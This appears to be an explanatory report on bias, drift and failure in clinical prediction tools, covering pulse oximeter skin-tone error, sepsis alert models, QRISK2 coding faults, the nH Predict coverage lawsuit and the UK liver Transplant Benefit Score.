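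The scatter of pulse oximeter errors affects patients, as does the average error. Benner and colleagues used pooled figures from Parr's review, in which the average error was 1.16 points for Black patients and 0.44 for White patients, with standard deviations of 4.48 and 3.80. On those figures, 14% of Black patients and 7% of White patients with a reading of 94% have a true saturation below 88%. Equalizing the average error would close only about half of that gap, because the rest comes from the wider scatter among Black patients. Clinicians therefore could not solve the problem just by subtracting a point from the readings of patients with darker skin.

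### Fewer false alarms

The table also shows that patients with darker skin get fewer false alarms, and EXAKT found this for all five models. Martin and colleagues say their results undermine the "simplistic view" that oximeters just work worse in darker skin. If readings differed between groups only by a constant shift, the effect would be the same as using a different alarm limit for each group. In the invented example, raising the limit for darker skin by 1.2 points, from 94% to 95.2%, would make both error rates identical to those for lighter skin.

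The AUROC weakens this defense, because it does not depend on the limit and also tended to be lower in darker skin, both in EXAKT and in Sjoding's Michigan data. The defense is also weaker because the two errors cause different harms. For someone at home with COVID-19, a false alarm could mean an unnecessary trip to hospital, while a missed alarm could mean staying at home as their lungs failed. False alarms also do some harm in hospital, because they can lead to oxygen and other treatment that a patient does not need. Setting the limit at 94% meant accepting some balance between these errors, but nobody chose the different balance that resulted for patients with darker skin.

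The bias in pulse oximeter readings differs between models and depends on the patient's skin tone and actual oxygen saturation, so Martin and colleagues conclude that their findings cannot support a single clinical rule for all oximeters. They advise clinicians to give more weight to trends than to single readings, particularly in patients with darker skin.

### Effects on treatment and diagnosis

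During the COVID-19 pandemic, clinicians used oximeter readings to decide whom to admit and whom to give oxygen. Parr and colleagues cite studies in which differences in oximeter performance were associated with gaps between Black and White patients in receiving supplemental oxygen, dexamethasone or remdesivir. If a device reads a percentage point too high as a patient's saturation falls, the reading crosses the treatment threshold later or not at all.

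It is less certain whether this led to deaths. Only four of the 15 studies in the review examined treatment or outcomes by both race and occult hypoxemia. From low-certainty evidence, the review concludes that Black patients with occult hypoxemia may receive poorer treatment than White patients with it. Some studies found more organ failure and higher odds of death among Black patients with occult hypoxemia than among White patients with it. But these studies compared patients using hospital records, and patients with occult hypoxemia may also be sicker in ways the records do not capture. The review found no studies of outpatients, for whom the devices in EXAKT were intended.

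Sleep clinics use oximeters to help diagnose sleep apnea, in which a person repeatedly stops breathing or breathes too little during the night. One common rule counts such an event only if blood oxygen falls by at least 4%. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a November 2026 study in which researchers at Mass General Brigham identified breathing events from airflow in two large cohorts and checked how many met the 4% rule. The proportion was 21% lower in Black participants than in White participants in one cohort and 20% lower in the other. When the researchers scored severity by changes in heart rate, they found no comparable difference.

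A 20% undercount can change a diagnosis. Doctors commonly classify 15 or more events an hour as moderate apnea, so someone who has 18 events an hour would be recorded as having about 14 and classified as mild.

Oximeter bias could cause this undercount only if it grew as oxygen dropped, because a constant bias would raise the readings before and during an event equally and leave the fall unchanged. If the device registered only 90% of each fall, a true fall of 4.3 points would appear as 3.9 and would not count. Laboratory studies do suggest that the skin-tone bias is larger at lower saturations. But the sleep researchers had no arterial samples, so the falls in oxygen may really have been smaller in Black participants for some other reason. Outcomes in both cohorts suggest that the oximeter was responsible. Among Black participants, severity scored by heart rate was associated with later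 cardiovascular events or death, while severity scored by oxygen was not significantly associated with them.

### Biased readings as inputs to other models

An oximeter's error carries over into prediction models that use oxygen saturation. The effect may be small in a model that produces a smooth score. For example, if each extra point of saturation lowers the predicted odds of death by 10%, a reading that is 1.2 points too high reduces a predicted risk of 20% to about 18%. Rules with a cut-off are more vulnerable to the error, as the alarm example shows.

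*Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict a patient's recorded race from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. The study used 844 Black and 844 White patients from a database of US intensive care admissions, matched by age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. The best model had an AUROC of 0.74, and oximeter readings contributed most. Without blood pressure, the AUROC was 0.72 with oximeter readings and 0.60 with arterial saturation in their place.

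The drop from 0.72 to 0.60 suggests that much of the racial information comes from the device rather than the patients' blood. However, Sjoding's team had drawn its intensive care group from the same database, so the drop does not independently confirm the bias. Models that used blood pressure without any oxygen readings still reached about 0.64, so the oximeter does not account for all of the racial information.

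A model that can infer race will not necessarily treat patients unfairly. A model that predicts death could use race to make up for faulty oximeter readings, just as race helped to make up for Black patients' incomplete family histories. But a model trained to predict a treatment decision, such as whether a doctor gave oxygen, would learn to repeat the omissions that the faulty readings caused.

### The FDA's draft guidance and newly cleared devices

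The FDA warned clinicians and patients in 2021 that skin pigmentation can affect oximeter accuracy. In January 2025, after two expert panels and a discussion paper, it published new draft testing recommendations in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). Under the draft, manufacturers should test new oximeters on at least 150 healthy volunteers and collect at least 3,000 paired measurements across saturations from 70% to 100%. At least a quarter of the volunteers should come from each of three bands of skin tone. A_RMS should be below 3%, and manufacturers should also show that accuracy does not differ unacceptably between skin tones.

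The last requirement is the main advance because it tests directly for the error that A_RMS conceals. Martin and colleagues doubt that it is strict enough. At saturations like those in EXAKT, the draft would allow a difference in bias of 1.5 points across 100° of ITA, about as large as the biggest difference they found. In the invented example, an oximeter with a 1.5-point gap would miss 50% of low saturations in darker skin and 16% in lighter skin.

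The draft also recommends that manufacturers check oximeters already on the market for performance differences by skin tone and submit the results, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. The FDA plans to publish a list of oximeters labeled as performing equally well across skin tones.

None of this is in force. The 2013 guidance applies until the new draft is final, and even final FDA guidance is not legally binding. Comments on the draft closed in March 2025. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the oximeter guidance only among documents "under construction". It has since moved up in priority. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on October 2 that finalizing it was among the agency's second-tier priorities for fiscal 2027, which the agency will publish if resources permit.

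Manufacturers are promoting new devices as more consistent across skin tones. Medtronic announced FDA clearance of Nell-EQ, an oximeter processor designed to give more consistent readings in diverse patients. Philips obtained clearance for a reusable clip sensor with an A_RMS of 1.6% "across diverse skin tones", according to Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*. That is good overall accuracy, but the hypothetical device that missed 42% of low saturations in darker skin had an A_RMS of 1.7%. To choose between products, a hospital would need the average error and scatter for each skin tone at saturations near its own alarm limits.

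## Records of models across time and between hospitals

A hospital prediction model can fail at a new site if the patients there differ from those it was developed on. It can also fail after deployment if patients, treatments or record software change while the formula stays the same.

### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

The patients scored by Epic's first sepsis model changed abruptly in spring 2020. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They used a threshold of 6 everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The table aligns the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case and gives daily figures for the week starting on each day.

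| Days from first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the week starting on day 21, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with alerts rose partly because there were fewer patients. Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, which kept many healthier patients away. If none of those patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. Extra alerts account for the rest of the increase, from 14% to 21%.

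Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts from a sepsis model, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter co-written by the chair of the committee that made the decision, explains that the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients with a certain fever and heart rate used to have bacterial sepsis. If 100 COVID-19 patients with the same signs are added to those 100 and none has a bacterial infection, the rate drops to 15%, but the model still predicts 30%. This is concept shift, and it happened because the model had no input for the new virus.

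Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious but give no accuracy figures. Wong and colleagues did not test accuracy either, but they point out that more than a quarter of patients hospitalized in the first wave died or needed a transfer to intensive care, which means many of the alerts may have identified people who really were very sick. Even so, the alerts may have done little good, because hospitals had built their response around bacterial sepsis, and antibiotics do not treat viruses. According to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Michigan was using the original model for live alerts again before it moved to version 2 in late 2024.

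### Slow drift and why AUROC can miss it

Gradual changes are less likely to provoke complaints. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven research models to predict sudden loss of kidney function during a hospital stay. They trained the models on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them, unchanged, on the next nine years of admissions. All seven still ranked patients about as well as before, but they increasingly overpredicted risk, and this was closely linked to changes in how often kidney injury occurred. A random forest and a neural network stayed better calibrated than the regression models.

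AUROC can miss this kind of drift because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Suppose the odds of a disease halve for everyone, but the disease looks the same in those who have it. Patients with predicted risks of 5%, 20% and 50% now have true risks of 2.6%, 11% and 33%. The AUROC does not change, because cases and non-cases still receive the same spread of scores. But a hospital that treats patients above a predicted risk of 15% is now treating the middle group at a true risk of 11%.

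Statisticians measure this kind of error by fitting a line to the new data:

logit(true risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk),

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Perfect calibration means a = 0 and b = 1. In the example, a is −0.69, the logarithm of one half, and b is still 1. The number b is the calibration slope. As *Perioperative risk scores* explains, a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

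*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four models for 18 to 24 months after a large health-care organization began using them. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time.

| Model | AUROC before deployment | First six months | Later | Slope before deployment | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
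| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Risk from CT and MR scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

A calibration slope of 0.71 is a serious error. If predictions of 10% are still correct, a prediction of 50% now corresponds to a true risk of about 35%, and a prediction of 2% to about 3%. The decline also appeared earlier in the slope than in the AUROC. Over the first three months, the slope fell by an average of 0.08, with a confidence interval far from zero, while the AUROC fell by 0.01, with an interval that reached zero. The scan model, however, had the largest fall in AUROC of the four models and the smallest fall in slope, so a hospital that monitored only calibration would have underestimated its decline.

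Calibration tended to worsen as more inputs were missing or late. For the ward model, missing inputs had a standardized association of −0.42 with the calibration slope, compared with −0.05 for changes in patient demographics. The missing items were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and incomplete nursing notes. These associations come from four unnamed models at one organization and do not prove that missing data caused the drift.

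A decade of drift can noticeably increase a ward's work. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports on a sepsis research model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010. Of every 100 patients admitted in 2017 to 2019, 11 had sepsis. At a threshold of 10%, the model would miss one more of those 11 than it would have missed in its training period, and it would raise seven more false alarms among the other 89.

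### Wrong codes in the QRISK2 heart-risk calculator

QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, and British general practitioners (GPs) use it to help decide who should have preventive treatment such as statins. The software company TPP had built the QRISK2 calculator into SystmOne, its record system for GPs. In April 2016 TPP discovered that SystmOne had been giving the calculator the wrong inputs.

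QRISK2 took diagnoses coded in Read 2, but SystmOne stored them in another coding system, CTV3. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reported that, according to TPP, the tool had lacked some clinical codes even before integration, and errors in translating between the two coding systems had made the problem worse. If a diagnosis has no translation, the calculator treats the patient as not having the condition. Someone with a true risk of 11% might then score 8% and fall below a treatment threshold of 10%. A wrong translation can also raise the score by adding a condition the patient doesn't have.

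The QRISK2 formula itself was sound. According to an official letter to GPs, published by the professional magazine Pulse, the fault arose only when SystmOne filled in the calculator from the record or used scores to search for patients. Scores were unaffected if a GP cleared the form and typed in the history by hand, or used the online version of QRISK2.

TPP estimated that the fault had affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients at about 2,600 practices, with some errors dating back to 2009. It expected most of the errors to be small and only a "handful" of patients to have crossed a treatment threshold. The UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA (2016), also judged the overall risk to be low. But TPP was responsible for the fault and made its estimate early, and a patient whose score was too low in 2009 could have gone seven years without a statin. The company fixed the fault in June 2016.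 Under NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017), practices could claim £6.50, funded by TPP, for each affected patient they reviewed. Reviewing 270,000 patients would cost about £1.8 million.

This fault would have been hard to find by monitoring outcomes, because QRISK2 predicts ten years ahead and TPP found the error after seven, before any affected patient's ten years were up. Checks for sudden changes might also have missed it, because the errors seem to date from when TPP added the calculator. A better test would have been to enter the same patients' histories into SystmOne and the online calculator and compare the scores. Any difference would have revealed the fault immediately, without waiting for patients' outcomes.

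### One formula at different hospitals

Moving a model to another hospital can change the patients, the records and the treatment at once. The most extensive evidence on the first Epic sepsis model comes from a study of nine networked US hospitals. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained that study's separate results from the researchers who conducted it.

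| Hospital | Hospitalizations | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |

At hospitals A and B, which had 41% of the hospitalizations, the model was barely better than guessing. According to the University of Michigan, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less severely ill.

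A high sepsis rate does not lower the AUROC by itself, so the explanation must be some characteristic of the patients. The pattern also depends heavily on hospitals A and B. The correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC is about −0.8 across all nine hospitals, but only about −0.2 without those two. The study covered January 2020 to June 2022, so the pandemic may have affected some hospitals' results more than others.

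Other Epic models lost varying amounts of accuracy outside the company's own tests. Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.79 for Epic's deterioration index, which predicts unplanned transfer to intensive care or death, compared with 0.80 from Epic's figures. The pooled AUROC was 0.76 for the end-of-life model, compared with 0.89 from Epic, and 0.62 for the missed-appointment model, compared with 0.77.

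The same threshold can produce very different alert rates in different settings. At a threshold of 6, the first sepsis model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalizations at Michigan but in only 4.9% of the visits that Ostermayer and colleagues studied at two county emergency departments in Texas. The alert in Texas appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart, which may account for some of the difference. Of the Texas patients without an alert, 97.7% did not develop sepsis within the six-hour window, but sepsis was so rare that a system with no alerts would have scored 97.4%. Counting sepsis at any point in the visit raised sensitivity to 41% and PPV to 31%, but alerts that came after sepsis had begun also counted as correct.

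Care can improve after a hospital introduces a model, even if the model is less accurate there. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers about 600,000 visits to two children's emergency departments before and after they introduced an alert. The alert prompted staff to meet and discuss whether the child might have sepsis. The model was less accurate than its vendor had reported, which the researchers attribute to differences in workflow, documentation and patients. After its introduction, children with sepsis received their first fluids 16.7 minutes sooner on average and their first antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, though chance could more easily explain the antibiotic result.

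The death rate among the septic children fell from 6.1% to 4.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The share of visits with sepsis rose from 0.28% to 0.34%. If the alert led doctors to identify milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even if no child had been saved. Other changes in care over those three years could also have affected the results.

### Sepsis Watch at Summa Health

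Sepsis Watch was developed at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues (2020) tested it there on held-out and later patients in *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 emergency department visits from 2020 and 2021 at Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 across four sites.

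Sepsis Watch ranked patients very well in a different kind of health system and during the pandemic. This is good evidence that a sepsis model doesn't have to lose most of its accuracy when a new health system uses it. It does not show that Sepsis Watch would have beaten Epic's model at the nine hospitals, because nobody ran the two on the same patients. Including emergency patients with minor problems may also have raised the AUROC, as it did at Mass General Brigham. Several of the model's developers also took part in the Summa study.

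The study's other measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, was between 0.18 and 0.25. This area is roughly the PPV averaged over all levels of sensitivity, so most alerts would be false at a typical threshold.

### What recalibration, retraining and thresholds can repair

Recalibration corrects a model's output without changing the model. The hospital estimates a and b from recent patients and replaces each prediction p with the risk whose logit is a + b × logit(p). *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* used this method, known as Platt scaling, because it suits small datasets. If the predicted odds are too high by the same factor for everyone, the hospital can keep b at 1 and estimate only a.

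Multiplying every patient's EuroSCORE-predicted odds of death by about 0.35 would lower the average predicted risk from 7.6% to roughly the actual death rate of 2.8%. A predicted risk of 20% would become about 8%.

As long as b is positive, recalibration keeps patients in the same order, so it cannot improve the AUROC. At hospital A, where the AUROC was 0.54, it would move almost every prediction close to the overall sepsis rate of 12%. The predictions would be right on average but would barely help clinicians decide whom to examine. A single correction also cannot fix errors that differ between patients with the same score, such as one patient with a COVID-19 fever and another with a bacterial infection.

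Retraining can change the ranking because it estimates new weights for the inputs or adds new inputs, but it needs far more data with known outcomes. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* warns that a model rebuilt only on new data, which are often scarcer, may overfit by learning chance patterns. Less drastic options include adjusting parts of the old model, such as the final branches of its decision trees.

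Unlabeled records, which lack outcomes, are easier to collect than labeled ones but may help less. In the intensive care study, a method that used 1,500 unlabeled records from 2017 to 2019 along with labeled records from 2008 to 2016 missed about as many septic patients as retraining on the labeled records alone.

Michigan could not have fixed the problem by retraining the model in April 2020, because it had only a few weeks of data on COVID-19 patients. With QRISK2, repairing the code translation fixed the cause of the errors, whereas retraining on the faulty records would have fitted the formula to them. Retraining also leaves any flaw in the label in place, and the new outcome data may reflect treatment prompted by the old model's alerts.

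Changing the threshold is the quickest remedy. Version 2 of Epic's model needed thresholds from 14 to 37 to reach the same sensitivity at different sites. A new threshold lets a hospital balance missed cases against false alarms, but only among the combinations that the model's ranking of patients allows. If the predicted risks are wrong, the hospital should recalibrate the model first, because a threshold based on the harms and benefits of treatment makes sense only if predicted risks match observed rates, so that about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome.

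### Drift alarms

A drift alarm compares a model's recent behavior with an earlier period. It can track the model's inputs, its scores or the accuracy of its predictions. Only accuracy shows directly that a model has got worse, but measuring it requires waiting for outcomes. In Kopanitsa's study, outcomes took one to three days for the ward model and two to eight weeks for the outpatient model. Kopanitsa therefore recommends using missing and late inputs as an early warning and confirming any problem once outcomes arrive.

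The pandemic figures show how such an alarm could work. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with a sepsis alert averaged 9.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. A common rule sets the alarm three standard deviations above the average, here at 10.3%. The share passed that limit in the week starting day 7, when it reached 10.6%. If the rule had been applied to the number of alerts instead, the alarm would have gone off two weeks later, because a fall in patient numbers initially hid the change. One hospital's figures would vary more than the total for 24 hospitals, so its limits would have to be wider. Staff also could not have learned from the alarm whether the extra alerts were wrong.

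Frequent checks create false alarms. If a hospital tests for drift every week and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 93% chance of at least one in a year, assuming the tests are independent. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* argues for methods that control these errors and need few labeled outcomes. It also cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

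Some newer methods check individual cases for problems. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, describe EMM, a radiology method that signals in real time when confidence in an AI tool's output is low. They suggest that policymakers consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring after deployment. Hospitals can also use staff reports, as Michigan did in 2020. Finlayson and colleagues recommend making such reports easy to file and telling the people who file them what resulted.

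## Investigations, lawsuits and official records

Reports from staff help only where staff can see a model's output and someone will listen to them. People who depend on an insurer or a national transplant service usually never see their scores. Reporters, courts and patient charities have brought some of these models to public attention. They often had good evidence about how an organization used a model, but much less about how accurate it was.

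### nH Predict and care after hospital

nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital, for example in a skilled nursing facility after a broken hip. It belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth. The disputed cases involve Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare coverage. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, the tool compares each new patient with a database of about six million others. Potter is a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry.

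STAT published its investigation of the tool in March 2023. According to Potter's account, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. Employees who missed the target risked discipline, regardless of what the patient's doctor had advised.

A target like that would do harm even if the predictions were excellent. Suppose ten patients look alike in the data, and the tool correctly predicts that they need 20 days of care on average. Individually, they need 10, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 21, 24, 30 and 38 days. If coverage stops at day 20 for everyone, four of them leave too early and lose 33 days of care between them, including 18 days lost by the patient who recovers most slowly.

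Managers may have applied the target to each employee's average, which would leave very little room for exceptions. In this example, the length of stay patients need has a standard deviation of about eight days, so the average for 100 patients would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.8 days, but the target allows only 0.2 days either way. An employee who arranged exactly the right care for every patient would meet it about one time in five, and would otherwise have to change some patient's stay to comply.

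The label may also be flawed, because how long past patients stayed depends partly on how long their insurers were willing to pay. If a patient went home because coverage ended, the stay can look like a quick recovery in the data.

### What the lawsuit alleges

The families of two patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Payerchin reported at the time, in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, that the class could include thousands of people in 21 states. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, which the plaintiffs blame on the algorithm. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died.

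It also alleges that patients who appealed such denials won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed. Many headlines called the first figure a "90% error rate", but it doesn't show how often denials overall were wrong. Out of 10,000 denials, those percentages would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980, and patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't.

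High reversal rates are also normal in Medicare Advantage. According to figures Potter cites, Medicare Advantage insurers together denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. That is a bad record for the insurers, but it means a 90% reversal rate is not by itself evidence of a faulty algorithm.

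UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. It has told the court that the plaintiffs' requests rest on a "faulty premise" about how it uses the tool, and says physician medical directors make the adverse decisions. Its Optum division also said that naviHealth is not generative AI, according to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. This is correct but has little bearing on the dispute, since an insurer could use a simple average to cut off care just as early.

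### What the court has decided

Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to proceed, but only where they concern UnitedHealthcare's own coverage documents. Those documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The central question is therefore whether UnitedHealthcare kept that promise, rather than whether nH Predict is accurate.

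In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the first stage of evidence gathering to the named plaintiffs and ordered the company to hand over much more (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth must produce documents on the goals behind nH Predict's development, on whether the tool was designed to replace physicians' decisions, and on the work of the company's internal AI review board. It must also produce performance and pay records for care coordinators and medical directors, which could show whether the 1% target existed and how managers enforced it. But it may withhold the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind nH Predict. Unless that changes, the plaintiffs will not be able to audit the model as researchers audited the cost algorithm.

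The order also cites an October 2024 report by a Senate subcommittee's staff, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled since the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests that the algorithm may have contributed, but UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time, and any of these could have raised the rate. The rate also includes denials for inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals, where naviHealth does not use nH Predict, according to a sworn company statement.

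The case was still far from a verdict in autumn 2026. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until September 14 to disclose experts supporting class certification, the step at which a judge decides whether they can sue on behalf of everyone affected. UnitedHealth had asked to add a defense under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that regulators have accepted. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) objected that the company had listed 23 defenses in March 2025 but not this one. The defense matters because the plaintiffs want damages for the extra premium that members allegedly paid for plans run this way. The two sides' *Joint Status Report* (2025) records that UnitedHealth has also reserved its arguments that the patients should have finished the Medicare appeals process first and that they sued the wrong party.

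No court has found that nH Predict replaced doctors' judgment. Humana, another naviHealth customer, faces a class action with nearly identical allegations. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told Medicare Advantage insurers that they may use an algorithm to help predict a patient's length of stay, but cannot end coverage based on the prediction alone.

### The UK's Transplant Benefit Score

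British health officials have published far more about the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS), so outsiders could examine the formula. NHS Blood and Transplant introduced the score in March 2018 to rank adults waiting for a liver. Its web page on the *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aims as gaining more years of life from donated livers and reducing deaths on the waiting list. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the working group behind the scheme compared several ways of offering livers and in 2014 recommended ranking patients by benefit.

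When a liver becomes available, a computer calculates each patient's score from 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, as *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* explains. In outline,

TBS = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival without a transplant.

One statistical model estimates how many days a patient would survive after the transplant, and another estimates how many days the patient would survive on the waiting list. The post-transplant estimate cannot exceed five years, or about 1,826 days, however long the patient might live.

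A 30-year-old might live 2.5 years without a transplant and 30 years with one, while a 65-year-old might live nine months without one and 12 years with one. Over a lifetime, the younger patient gains 27.5 years and the older one 11.25. If only the first five years are counted, the younger patient gains 2.5 years and the older one 4.25, so the older patient gets the liver. The younger patient would gain more only if the limit were longer than 13.75 years.

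### Scores by age

In a modeling study published in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*, Attia and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern using real blood results and ages from people assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit between 2002 and 2023, with representative synthetic data for the score's other inputs. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete data and were sick enough to qualify for the UK waiting list, which normally requires a score of at least 49 on UKELD, a UK measure of liver disease severity. The table gives medians.

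| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant, days | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, days | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older group scored almost twice as high, although its liver disease was no more severe. Nearly all of the gap comes from the second row. Predicted survival after a transplant hardly differs by age because most recipients in both groups live for most of the five years. The score was meant to combine need with benefit, so this makes it work much like a measure of need alone, in which age counts heavily.

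Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer with a UKELD below 49, while many younger patients would have needed one above 60. The American and continental European systems the team used for comparison favored neither age group.

Older people may in fact die sooner while waiting than younger people with equally damaged livers. NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the models on newer data in a 2020 paper, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, and found that age was a statistically significant predictor of survival on the list but not of survival after a transplant. But nobody can observe how long a patient who receives a liver would have lived without it. If surgeons used to transplant the sickest young patients quickly, the records would make waiting look safer for the young than it was. Attia and colleagues warn that such biases and the short follow-up may limit the accuracy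 of the predictions, though their study could not measure by how much.

The study modeled scores and did not follow actual offers. The evidence on real waiting times comes from BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, which reported that younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than those over 60. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger patients seemed unable to get a liver however ill they became. They trace this to technical decisions that had looked minor.

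The five-year limit was one of those decisions. The designers lacked longer-term data when they set up the scheme, according to PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025). PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in people in their twenties or thirties. The charity also objects that the score ignores quality of life, since some patients describe their time on the waiting list as existing rather than living.

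### Patients with liver cancer

The score uses separate models for patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, reported that a patient with a failing liver and a tumor could have a longer predicted survival without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient with no tumor, and so be placed lower on the list.

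The training data probably explain this. Doctors often list cancer patients because of the tumor, while the liver still works fairly well. A model trained only on such patients associates liver cancer with surviving for some time on the list. When it scores someone whose liver is also failing, it may give too much weight to that group's good survival. The original cancer model was trained on only 660 registrations, compared with 3,859 for the other model, so its data included few unusual cases that could have corrected this.

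Defenders of the score reply that young cancer patients often have stable livers, and that an early transplant can turn out badly if the cancer returns. This may justify giving some of them lower priority, but it does not explain how a tumor could improve a patient's chances of surviving without a new liver. The scheme's monitoring committee had also raised concerns about the number of livers offered to cancer patients, and in November 2019 NHS Blood and Transplant's liver advisory group agreed to review their access to transplants.

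### The case for the score

*The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation, run before the launch, that compared benefit-based ranking with ranking by need, ranking by outcome and the old system. Benefit-based ranking reduced deaths on the waiting list and saved the most years of life across the population. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) reported on the first two years of real use in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Deaths on the waiting list fell, and survival after transplants did not get worse. Death rates on the list also became more equal across age groups, which is a reasonable form of fairness.

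Results over a longer period are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports the share of patients who died or became too sick for a transplant within a year of joining the list. That share was 10% or 11% before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since, depending on the year. The review found no significant change in survival one year after a transplant.

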